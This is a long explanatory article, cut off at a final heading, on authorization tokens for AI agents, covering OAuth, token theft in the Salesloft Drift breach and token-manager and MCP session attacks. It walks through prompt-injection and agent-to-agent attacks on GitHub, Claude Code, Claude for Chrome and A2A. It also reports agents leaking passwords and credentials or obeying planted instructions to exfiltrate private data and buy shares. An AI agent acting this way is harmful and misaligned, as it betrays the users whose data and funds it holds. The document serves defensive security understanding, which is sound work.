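# How AI agents should treat authorization tokens that may be stolen or replayed

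## What does a valid authorization token prove?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions for a person or a company. It might read mail, query a database, change code or pay a bill. Most of these actions happen on computers that belong to somebody else, and each of those computers has to decide which requests to serve. It decides largely by checking a credential: a piece of data that the agent sends along with its request. Anyone who can read a piece of data can copy it, and a copied credential often works as well as the original. Even an original, in the right hands, can end up serving a purpose its issuer never had in mind. So people who build and run agents have to settle how much weight a valid credential should carry. (The word "token" here means a credential. It has nothing to do with the units of text, also called tokens, that language models process.)

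Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization establishes what that party may do. An authorization token works much like a cinema ticket, which lets the holder in without establishing who they are. In *Back to the Future*, a post on agents, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that bearer tokens and static API keys "do not prove identity", because any person or program that gets hold of one can use it.

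For agents, even how to prove authorization is unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public separate questions about identifying, authenticating and authorizing agents. One of the authorization questions is how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action. They wrote the paper for NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. The centre's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI), still lists the project as soliciting comments.

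### Kinds of credential

The simplest credential an agent is likely to hold is an API key. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands a service offers to other programs. The key is a long string the service gives a customer to send with each command. NIST describes API keys as giving broad access with no finer limits on what the caller may do. Many are also long-lived, and people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

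An access token does a similar job, but with limits. It represents permission to do certain things for a certain time. Some access tokens are reference numbers that the service looks up. Others contain the permission itself, with a digital signature so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. When an access token expires, a program can get another by sending a refresh token to the server that issued the first one. The program never sends the refresh token to the service where the work happens. Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that refresh tokens are particularly important for agents, which may keep working long after the user's last click. Refresh tokens are also more useful to a thief, since one can yield a series of access tokens.

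After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a session identifier, usually in a cookie, so that the user does not have to log in again on every page. An agent that operates a browser for someone works inside such a session. NIST's *Session Management*, part of its digital identity guidelines, requires the secret behind a session to be at least 64 bits long and to come from an approved random generator. This makes the secret impractical to guess, but does not prevent someone from copying it. The same guidelines forbid services from treating an access token, on its own, as a sign that the user is present, because the token may stay valid long after the user has left.

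Signed instructions are messages that order or approve an action and carry a digital signature. The signer computes the signature from the message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A signed instruction usually concerns one action, whereas an API key or access token allows a range of them.

### One grant, from consent to API call

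Most access tokens reach agents through OAuth, a standard for letting one program use a person's account at another service. Before OAuth, people gave the program their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and it got far more access than it needed. The user could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too, and a break-in at any one program exposed everything the password protected. People now do the same with agents, and NIST calls handing over personal and company credentials a common pattern.

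Suppose a company wants its finance agent to read invoices and schedule payments in an online accounting service. Under OAuth's most widely recommended procedure, the authorization code grant, the finance manager gives consent as follows.

1. The agent's software sends the manager's browser to an authorization server, a server that the accounting service trusts to issue tokens. The request names the agent's software, the permissions it wants and a return address.
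2. The authorization server logs the manager in and asks whether to allow this. The password goes to that server alone, and the agent never sees it.
3. If the manager agrees, the server sends the browser back to the return address with an authorization code. Hardt recommends that the code live for ten minutes at most and forbids using it twice. If someone does present it again, the server must refuse and should, where possible, revoke every token it has issued on the strength of that code.
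4. The agent's software sends the code directly to the authorization server and, if it has credentials of its own, authenticates itself.
5. The server checks that it issued this code to this software and that the return address matches. It replies with an access token, a lifetime (3,600 seconds in Hardt's example) and perhaps a refresh token.
6. The agent calls the accounting service. In the header of the request it puts the word "Bearer" followed by the token. The service checks the token and, if it is valid, does what the request asks.

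The manager takes part only in the second step. The sixth step may repeat hundreds of times, for invoices that did not exist when the manager clicked, and each repetition relies on that one decision.

Agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside services, can follow much the same path. As added precautions, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the agent's software to name the intended server when requesting both consent and the token, and to send the token with every request. The software also generates a secret at the start and reveals it when redeeming the code, which shows that the same party began the procedure and redeemed the code. But authorization is optional in the protocol. Tool servers that run on the user's machine and communicate with the agent over a local text channel are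 supposed to take their credentials from the machine's environment, so an agent may well hold credentials that did not come from a consent screen.

### Why services let a bearer token suffice

The token in the sixth step is a bearer token. A companion standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines this as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it. The holder does not have to prove anything else, such as possession of a cryptographic key.

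The issuer of a bearer token sets limits on its use. The token's scope is the list of actions it permits. Its audience is the service, or small set of services, that may accept it. Its expiry is the moment it stops working, and Jones and Hardt advise a lifetime of an hour or less. In *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, the current guidance, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues recommend that each service check on every request that the token was meant for that service and for that action on that resource, and refuse the request if it was not. A valid token shows the accounting service that the right authorization server issued it, that it has not expired, and that it covers scheduling payments there, but it does not show who sent it.

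There are good reasons for this. One is simplicity. The agent's software only has to copy a string into a header, and the accounting service only has to understand one kind of token, whether the manager logged in by password, phone or hardware key. The bigger reason is scale. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft, compares two designs. In a stateful system, a central server keeps a record of every session, and services must check with it that a session is still valid. An administrator can end a session there immediately, but designers have long considered stateful systems too slow for large, decentralised systems and poorly suited to API calls. In a stateless system, the token carries all the necessary information, signed by the issuer, and the service can check it without contacting a central server. This design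 can handle large volumes of calls and works between organisations that share no central server, but a token is hard to revoke before it expires.

Another reason to honour a valid token is that people find constant requests for credentials so tiresome that they look for ways round them, which is why NIST prefers sessions. The accounting service is also poorly placed to second-guess the manager, because it receives only a request to schedule a payment, without the conversation behind it. If someone with the right to decide has already decided, it is sensible for the service to leave the decision to them and honour the token, provided the token is narrow and short-lived, which limits the harm from an occasional theft.

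I think this argument is sound for a program that keeps its tokens secret and uses them the same way every time.

Agents make both conditions harder to meet. *Back to the Future* describes them carrying keys and tokens across many networks and tools, where each hop is another chance for a leak. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) adds that agents retry failed steps automatically, call tools in parallel and delegate to one another, which undermines the usual assumption that an authorization is used exactly once and in one setting. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens, which protect against some of the leaks because they work only if the sender also proves possession of a particular key.

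### An instruction to pay $4,800

Suppose the finance agent receives a message telling it to pay a supplier's $4,800 invoice. The message has a digital signature that verifies against the finance manager's public key. The agent can conclude that the manager's private key signed this exact message and that nobody has altered it since, for example by changing $480 to $4,800. The signature leaves four other questions open.

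The agent does not know whether the manager signed, because anyone who steals a signing key can use it to make valid signatures. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount two such cases. In the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020, intruders gained access to signing certificates and used them to forge identity statements that would have passed a correct signature check. In another attack, foreign actors used a stolen signing key to get into government email and took more than 60,000 messages from a single agency. The second case was partly a failure of checking, because the email systems accepted a key that should only have worked for the vendor's commercial customers.

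The agent also can't tell from the signature whether the order still stands. If the manager signed it on Monday and cancelled it on Tuesday, after the supplier admitted to a billing error, the signature would still verify on Wednesday. An expiry date inside the signed text would let the agent reject an old order, but not one that the manager withdrew an hour after signing.

A payment order with a valid token may already have been paid. The signed order looks the same before and after payment, so the agent needs a record of what it has paid. A unique number in each order helps if someone keeps a list of the numbers already used. This can still fail if the system issues a new token for an old approval, which *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls semantic replay.

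Last, the manager may not have meant to authorize this payment. The signature covers the text of the message, but not the things the text refers to. If the message says to pay the attached invoice, and someone has swapped the attachment for one with a different bank account, the agent can follow a genuine order and send the money to a stranger. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone without authority has tricked it into using its own. Having the signature also cover the attachment would stop the swap from working, but it would not help a manager who had been fooled by a fake invoice before signing.

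### Presenting, receiving and finding credentials

How an agent should handle these gaps depends on its role in using the token. When the finance agent schedules a payment, it presents a token and the accounting service checks it. The agent is responsible for keeping the token secret and using it only for the work the agent was given.

When the signed order arrives, the agent is receiving a credential as grounds for acting, so the agent or the software around it has to do the checking that the service does elsewhere. A single payment can involve both receiving and presenting a credential. The agent accepts the manager's order and then presents its own access token to the accounting service, which receives only that token. If the order was forged or out of date, the service can't detect the problem, and the access token still passes its check.

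An agent can also come across a credential that nobody gave it. While looking for the invoice in a shared folder, the finance agent might open an old configuration file and find an administrator's key to the company's bank account. The key may well work, but that shows only that the bank would accept it, not that anyone wanted the agent to have it. NIST warns that agents pursuing a goal may find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain more access than they were given.

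### Theft, replay and misuse

Three kinds of failure follow from all this, and the $4,800 payment can illustrate each.

- Theft is getting hold of a credential without permission: an intruder copies the finance agent's access token from a server log and schedules a $4,800 payment to an account of their own.
- Replay is presenting a captured token or message again, in a place or at a time its issuer did not intend: someone resends last month's signed order, and the agent pays the supplier another $4,800.
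- Misuse of a valid token is using it, while it is still in its rightful holder's hands, for something its issuer never meant: a fake invoice in the agent's inbox leads it to pay a fraudster $4,800 with its own token.

Jones and Hardt use "replay" only for reusing a token at the same service, and "token redirect" for when an attacker takes it to a different service that wrongly accepts it. In its wider sense, "replay" covers both.

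These three problems can overlap, as when a thief replays a stolen token, but they need different remedies. A one-hour expiry limits what the intruder can do with the copied access token. It doesn't help with last month's order, which the agent can catch only by remembering that it has already paid. Neither measure helps with the fake invoice, because the token is fresh, the agent is its proper holder, and the accounting service is the right one.

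## How are tokens stolen from AI agents?

A thief needs only a copy of the finance agent's access token to use it. Agents tend to leave copies on the machine where they run, in the text the model works from, and on the servers of companies that connect agents to outside services.

### Where agents' credentials lie

Many developers give an agent a text file of standing instructions, which it reads at the start of each task. Putting an API key in that file is convenient, but it exposes the key to anyone who can read the project's files. In *The New .env*, the security company Radware reports searching code repositories for nine types of these files. Keys for Google's Gemini models dominated the results. The search also found payment-service keys and connection details for live databases, including passwords. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential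 appeared in none of the project's other documentation, so checking only that documentation would have missed it.

Environment variables are values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Storing a key in one keeps it out of the project's files, but other programs running under the same user account can often read it. The Model Context Protocol's current security guidance warns that tool servers on the user's machine run with the same privileges as the agent's software, so a malicious server can copy whatever the agent could. One of its examples is a startup command that runs a hostile package and then sends the user's private login key to an outside website.

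Agents on rented cloud servers are also vulnerable because such a server can usually get its own credentials from a fixed internal address. A malicious tool server can give the agent's software that address in place of an authorization server's. The software then fetches the cloud server's credentials, and an error message may carry them back to the attacker. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) therefore advises developers to block requests to private addresses.

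The model's context is everything it is working from, including its instructions, the conversation, files it has opened and the results of earlier steps. If the finance agent opens a configuration file to look up a server's name, any passwords in the file enter the context, and the model may repeat them in a reply, an email or code. Software often saves this material as chat history or logs, where a token stays readable long after the task ends. A token leaked from a log does more damage if the agent's software requested every permission the service offers at the outset, which MCP's guidance discourages.

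Some companies also store tokens for many customers, so that each customer's agent can reach mail, files or sales records without the customer having to manage the tokens. A single break-in at such a company can expose every customer's tokens.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

This happened in August 2025 to Drift, an AI agent that chats with visitors on companies' websites. Drift belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep client records and support requests, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections.

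The intruder had gained access months earlier. From March to June 2025, they had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a site where developers store code, according to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. They downloaded code, added a guest user, used GitHub access tokens to look for more secrets, and copied some from environment variables. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud servers and took the OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and Salesloft did not explain it in its summary of the finished investigation either.

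From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the main aim was to harvest more credentials. The intruder searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. On 9 August the intruder also used tokens from another integration, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

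One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the theft. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August, and over the next four days counted records, studied how the support team handled cases and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August the intruder switched to a new internet address, copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what had happened from the remaining logs. Customers had sometimes pasted credentials into their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

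Salesloft and Salesforce ended the Salesforce thefts on 20 August by revoking all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens there. By then the stolen tokens had worked for at least twelve days. Salesloft has said only that it noticed "a security issue in the Drift application". The Hacker News (2025) reported that the thief had also taken refresh tokens, so shorter-lived access tokens would probably not have helped much. Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August.

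The clean-up took longer. Salesloft at first told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected. On 28 August Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. It could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys Drift used to identify itself, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

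The number of organisations that lost data is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and a later report in The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. Some later accounts drop the "potentially", including Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, which gives 700 or more as the number compromised. The intruder also tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta itself, a company that sells login software. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, the attempt failed because the account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

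### Tokens filed under the wrong user

An attacker can trick a platform that holds tokens into recording a victim's token as the attacker's, without breaking into the platform. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Hacking and Securing Connection-based OAuth Architectures*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. They studied platforms on which outside developers build agents. On each platform, a central "token manager" obtains and stores the OAuth tokens, while the agent keeps only a connection ID, which points to one user's token for one agent and one tool.

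In ordinary OAuth, the same program starts the consent procedure and receives the token, but here the agent starts the procedure and the token manager receives the token. The OAuth standards do not cover this split, so each platform devised its own way to coordinate the two, and several omitted a check that the standards provide. The simplest attack is session fixation.

1. The attacker asks an agent to connect to a file-storage account and receives a link to the consent page.
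2. The attacker sends the link to a victim.
3. The victim clicks it and approves. If the victim has approved the same connection before, the storage service may not ask again.
4. The token manager receives the victim's token and files it under the attacker's connection, which gives the attacker access to the victim's files.

The remedy is to check that the person who finished the procedure is the one who started it. After consent, the token manager sends the browser to the agent's own website, which looks up the logged-in user and sends that identity back to the token manager. This is hard for an agent inside a messaging app such as Slack, because a browser cannot easily return the user to the agent. For such cases, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, has the user copy a PIN into the chat.

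The extra redirect creates a new weakness if an attacker can change its destination, because the victim's authorization code then goes to the attacker. Luo and colleagues found two cases of this in Microsoft products and used one to steal Outlook emails. A token manager can prevent this attack by accepting only destinations that exactly match the agent's registered address.

Other attacks exploit client IDs that agents share. Many platforms register only once with each tool, so all their agents use the same client ID. After a user approves one agent, the tool may approve an attacker's agent without prompting the user again. Giving each agent its own client ID prevents this.

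Agents may also share a return address. An attacker can exploit this by building an agent with a fake tool whose consent page forwards the victim to a genuine service. The service sends its authorization code to the shared address, and the token manager, which has the fake tool on record for this procedure, sends the code to the attacker. In Copilot Studio, one click by a victim let the attacker log in to the victim's agent as the victim, even though that agent accepted only users from the victim's organisation. The fix is a separate return address for every tool of every agent.

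The team found 16 vulnerabilities across seven token managers: five session fixations, two unsafe redirects, three shared client IDs and six cases of the fake-tool attack. Vendors had fixed eight of them by the time of the talk, including all four in Microsoft's two token managers. The researchers also worked with the security teams of the agent platforms Arcade and Coze, and Arcade changed a proposal it had made for MCP that could also have allowed session fixation.

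### Session hijacking in MCP

MCP had a related weakness. Until July 2026, a remote tool server could assign a session identifier when an agent's software connected, and the software then sent it with every request. The server used the identifier to keep track of the conversation. It was never a reliable way to tell who was calling, but a server that made no other check would in effect accept it as proof of identity.

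Model Context Protocol's 2025 guidance describes two ways a thief could use a stolen session identifier. The thief could send requests with it, which a poorly secured server would carry out as if they came from the original user. The thief could also send material to the victim's agent. Where several servers share a message queue, the thief sends one server a message under the stolen identifier, and a second server collects the message from the queue and delivers it to the agent as if it were a reply. The finance agent might ask for unpaid invoices and get a list that the thief wrote.

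The guidance requires servers that use authorization to verify every incoming request, and forbids them from using sessions for authentication. A server that follows these rules will reject requests from a thief who has the session identifier but no access token. Session identifiers must also be unpredictable. Servers should store session data under the session identifier combined with a user ID taken from the verified token, so that someone logged in as another user cannot access it.

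The tool-server library oatpp-mcp did not follow this advice. According to PolicyLayer, researchers at the security firm JFrog found that it used a memory address as the session identifier. Memory addresses tend to repeat, which makes them far easier to guess than random numbers.

The July 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol, mainly so that any of a company's servers could handle any request. A server that needs to keep information between requests can now issue a handle, such as a shopping basket ID, which the model sends back in a later request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Akamai, a security company, credits the change with ending session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that developers now have to protect the stored information themselves.

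Model Context Protocol's newer guidance describes "state handle hijacking", in which a thief presents somebody else's handle, and gives much the same rules as before. Unlike the old identifier, which travelled in a part of the request that the model did not see, the handle is in the model's context and can leak from there like any other secret.

### Agents that give secrets away

Agents can also leak credentials without an intruder or a malicious instruction. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case from the security company NordLayer. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer and leaked working passwords. It repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and later reported that it had leaked production passwords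 and tokens for a human-resources system. Udinmwen notes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. This single case does not show how often agents leak credentials this way.

Other researchers have tested whether an outsider can persuade an agent to hand over secrets. Varonis Threat Labs gave Pinchy, an agent running on the open-source agent software OpenClaw, a mailbox of realistic but invented messages and credentials. After receiving a convincing phishing email, Pinchy forwarded cloud keys and database connection and server login details to an outside Gmail address, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation*.

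Okta's researchers also studied OpenClaw in *Phishing the agent* and concluded that AI guardrails aren't enough. In one test, according to longform.social, they tried to trick OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, into giving up an OAuth token. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

*Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, distinguishes three reasons for such leaks. An agent may fail to recognise that information is sensitive, fail to consider who will receive it, or misunderstand its organisation's rules. Pinchy's email involved at least one of the first two failures, since cloud keys are always sensitive and the recipient was a stranger.

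Most figures on the scale of the problem cover software in general. For its 2026 report, GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed credentials, found 28.6 million new "hardcoded" secrets, which are credentials that developers had written directly into code. This total doesn't show how many belonged to agents.

Thieves have also become faster. In September 2026 Google described a criminal group that had used a team of AI agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). Revoking Drift's Salesforce tokens took twelve days, which would be far too long against such an attack. Google also described a group called TeamPCP that plants credential-stealing programs in widely used software packages. One of these programs, in use since April 2026, tampers with the workspaces of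 AI coding assistants.

### Why a stolen token is hard to notice

A bearer token passes the same checks whether its owner or a thief uses it. The service can detect possible theft only from the circumstances of a request, such as where it comes from, which software sent it and how much data it would retrieve.

The Drift intruder's traffic was fairly conspicuous. Some requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and some came from a program that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". After the thefts, Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, and that they should treat a successful connection from anywhere else as suspect. Cloudflare, which has its own threat research team, learned of the intrusion from Salesforce and Salesloft.

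A thief who copied the finance agent's usual calls would leave fewer clues. An agent may read two thousand records one night and none the next, depending on its task, so a burst of activity is weak evidence of theft. Many agents run on rented cloud servers, and a thief can rent one from the same provider. The Drift intruder did some of the work from Amazon's cloud. A thief who controls the agent's own machine can even send requests from the agent's usual address. Limits on volume do not help much if the thief looks them up first, as the intruder did at Cloudflare.

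The customer may also have little evidence to examine. Drift's requests went from one outside company to another without passing through the customer's network, and Cloudflare notes that such traffic can be difficult to log. Some tool servers add to the problem by forwarding the agent's token to another service instead of using their own. MCP forbids this, partly because the other service's logs may then attribute requests to the wrong sender, and because a thief with a stolen token can use the tool server as a relay.

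Okta's list of approved addresses stopped the intruder without anyone having to notice the theft. This method works for an agent that always connects from the same few addresses, but fails if the thief can connect from one of them.

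## How can an attacker use an agent's token without stealing it?

An attacker who cannot copy the finance agent's token may still be able to make the agent send a harmful request with it. Computer scientists knew about this problem long before AI agents existed.

### Hardy's confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the software architect Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for the compiler's debugging information.

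The compiler kept statistics about how people used the programming language in a file in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were there too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

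The operating system applied its rule correctly, because the request came from the compiler and the compiler had permission. The customer did not have permission, but the operating system had no way to detect that the file name came from the customer. Limiting the compiler to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have ruined the statistics file by naming it instead.

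Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could reject file names in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry for every sensitive file anyone added. Tymshare eventually let the compiler specify whether each request used its own permission or the customer's. But some programs soon needed more than two choices, and other things besides files needed protection.

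According to Hardy, the problem is that the compiler "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority separate. The code for writing debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler an extra permission. Similarly, an agent that summarises public bug reports can do little harm until someone also connects it to private files.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

A program has ambient authority if it only has to name an object and an action, and the system decides whether to allow the action based on the program's identity or role. On most computers, for example, a program can generally open any file that the person who started it can open. An agent with a broad access token is in much the same position. When the finance agent schedules a payment, its request contains the token and, separately, the number of the bank account to pay. The token covers payments to any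 account, so it covers this one whether the number came from the manager or from a fraudster's email.

Hardy's solution is a capability, which identifies one object and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name would not help. Hardy's company, Key Logic, built an operating system on this principle. He reports that such systems were usually smaller than conventional ones, because capabilities replaced many separate security mechanisms.

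For the finance agent, a capability could be a token that permits one payment of $4,800 to one bank account. When the manager approved an invoice, the accounting service would issue a token for that payment alone. A fake invoice in the agent's inbox would come without a token, and the agent couldn't pay it because it would have no general power to make payments.

This helps an agent less than it helps a compiler, however. A compiler's programmers decided in advance which capability it would use for statistics and which for debugging, whereas a language model chooses as it works, based partly on what it has just read. Suppose the finance agent properly holds one capability to read the salary file and another to email a supplier. An attacker who can influence the agent's choices may get it to use both to email the salaries to the supplier. Capabilities limit what a tricked agent can reach,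 but it can still misuse the access it needs for its work.

### How prompt injection confuses an agent

A language model receives the user's request, its standing instructions and the documents it reads all as text, and it can misjudge which parts to obey. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content an agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. Like the compiler, the agent then uses its authority to carry out an action the attacker chose.

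The agent's position is worse than the compiler's in some ways. Hardy's customer was entitled to use the compiler, but anyone who knows the finance agent's email address can send it text. The most harm the compiler could do was write its output to the wrong file, while a tricked agent can use any of its tools, in any order.

An attacker can use an invoice for prompt injection, by including an instruction to skip the approval step, or for ordinary fraud, by listing a false bank account. A single invoice may contain both. The false account could fool even an agent that takes orders only from its manager. Designs that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data are meant to stop the injected instruction, and may do nothing about the false account.

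### The GitHub demonstration

Anyone with a GitHub account can report a problem with a public repository by opening an "issue", a short post that the repository's owner will probably read. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an attacker could use such a post to access private repositories.

The researchers set up a test user who had connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account held a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects and information.

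1. The researchers, as the attacker, opened an issue in the Pacman repository that contained instructions for an agent.
2. The user asked the agent, which was running on the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read through the issues, reached the planted one and followed its instructions. It opened the private repositories and read what was in them.
4. It wrote what it had found into a pull request, which is a proposal to change a repository's contents. The proposal was for the Pacman repository, so anyone could read it.

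The pull request revealed details of the private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

The agent used the user's authority throughout. The attacker only posted an issue in a public repository and read a public pull request, which GitHub lets any member do. The user was allowed to read the private repositories and propose changes to the public one, so GitHub had no reason to refuse the agent's requests to do so. Invariant Labs concludes that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone.

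By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each use of a tool, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack when the agent moved from public issues to private repositories. But according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The company recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and wrote a rule that restricts it to one repository per session. Invariant Labs has an interest in recommending such rules because it offers software that enforces them, but this rule would have blocked the attack. The rule would also block some legitimate tasks that need two repositories, such as copying a fix from a private project to a public one.

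### Agents that answer to a repository

The user in Invariant Labs' demonstration was present, but many agents start work without anyone asking them to. GitHub Actions runs programs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as when someone opens an issue. Anthropic provides an Action that runs its coding agent, Claude Code, to sort issues or review proposed changes. By default, this agent can read and change the code, the issues, and the files that control the repository's automation. The repository's maintainers grant it these permissions when they install it.

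To keep outsiders from steering the agent, Anthropic designed the Action to start only if the person who triggered it had permission to change the repository. But *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that the check let through any GitHub App, a type of account for automated programs, on the assumption that the repository's administrators had installed it. Anyone can create a GitHub App and use it to open issues in public repositories where it isn't installed. An outsider could therefore use an issue to put text in front of Claude, and Claude would act on that text with the repository's permissions.

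In RyotaK's attack, Claude gave away credentials that an outsider could exchange for a token with write access to the repository. After that, the attack was an ordinary case of a stolen token. One vulnerable repository held the source code of the Action itself, so an attacker could have passed malicious code to every project that used it. RyotaK reported the vulnerability on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

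RyotaK also found a way around the check that did not need a GitHub App. Some repositories, following an example that Anthropic had published, let anyone trigger an agent that sorted new issues. An outsider could trick this agent into revealing a token that could edit other people's issues. The outsider would then wait for a trusted developer to open an issue asking for Claude's help, and change the text before Claude read it. The check would pass because a trusted developer had opened the issue, but Claude would read the outsider's words. In response, Anthropic made the Action ignore issues and comments edited after it starts.

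Microsoft found another weakness in the same Action. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment where Claude ran commands, but Claude's file-reading tool could still access them. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it.

Microsoft started this research after seeing people attempt prompt injection in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors. One target was a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where an AI bot responded to every new issue and could read files and propose changes. Someone opened an issue that looked like a request for "diagnostic telemetry" but contained exact steps for adding malicious code to a page. The bot made the change. The code would have stolen visitors' session tokens, but only if a person or an automated process had accepted the bot's proposal. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy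 to test which attacks worked. The person had no permission to write to the repository, but could make the change through the bot, which did.

At least one attack of this general kind has happened outside testing. According to RyotaK's timeline, someone exploited a similar misconfiguration in the GitHub Actions of Cline, another AI coding tool, on 17 February 2026.

Microsoft advises developers to follow a "Rule of Two", which says that an AI workflow should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, have access to secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. The agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration did all three. The finance agent does too, because its job is to read invoices from strangers, access the company's accounts and make payments. To follow the rule, the company would have to divide the job, for example by letting one agent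 read invoices and another program make payments that a person has approved.

### A forged click

An attacker can also misuse an agent's authority by forging a user's click, without writing anything to persuade the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a weakness that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. The extension runs one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

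Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had let Claude act without asking. The rival extension did not have to steal the user's Google password or session cookie, because Claude was already working in a browser where the user had logged in. The requests would have looked to Google like the user's own.

### Agent session smuggling

The text that misleads an agent can also come from another agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in 2025 with two agents connected through Agent2Agent (A2A). A2A is an open standard that lets agents from different organisations give each other tasks and hold a conversation about them. Unit 42 calls the attack agent session smuggling.

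The victim was a financial assistant that could look up a customer's investments and buy shares. It got market news from a research assistant run by someone else, which in this test was malicious. The customer asked for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the request on. Before answering, the research assistant sent back instructions that it presented as part of processing the request. The financial assistant followed them and bought ten shares with its own purchasing tool. The research assistant then delivered the news summary as expected.

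An ordinary customer would probably have seen only the summary, although the purchase appeared in the financial assistant's activity log, between the request for news and the reply. In a separate test, the research assistant used a series of harmless-looking questions to get the financial assistant to disclose its standing instructions, its list of tools and its conversation with the customer. An attacker could use this method to learn which tools the victim has before trying to misuse one.

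Session smuggling differs from the session hijacking that MCP's guidance warns about, in which a thief uses a stolen session identifier. Here the research assistant was a legitimate party to a conversation that the financial assistant had started. Unit 42 recommends that agents prove their identity with signed descriptions of themselves, but acknowledges that this does not help when a trusted agent turns malicious. It considers the best defence to be having a person approve each sensitive action through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. It also suggests that the financial assistant compare each new instruction with the original task. The original task was a request for news, so a fairly crude comparison might have caught the share purchase. The attack would have been harder to catch if the customer had asked for help with buying shares and the research assistant had only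 changed which ones.

Unlike a planted document, a malicious agent can adjust its next message to the victim's last reply. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the technique outside its own tests. It found no flaw in A2A itself, but warns that any system whose agents remember a conversation with an outsider could have the same problem.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

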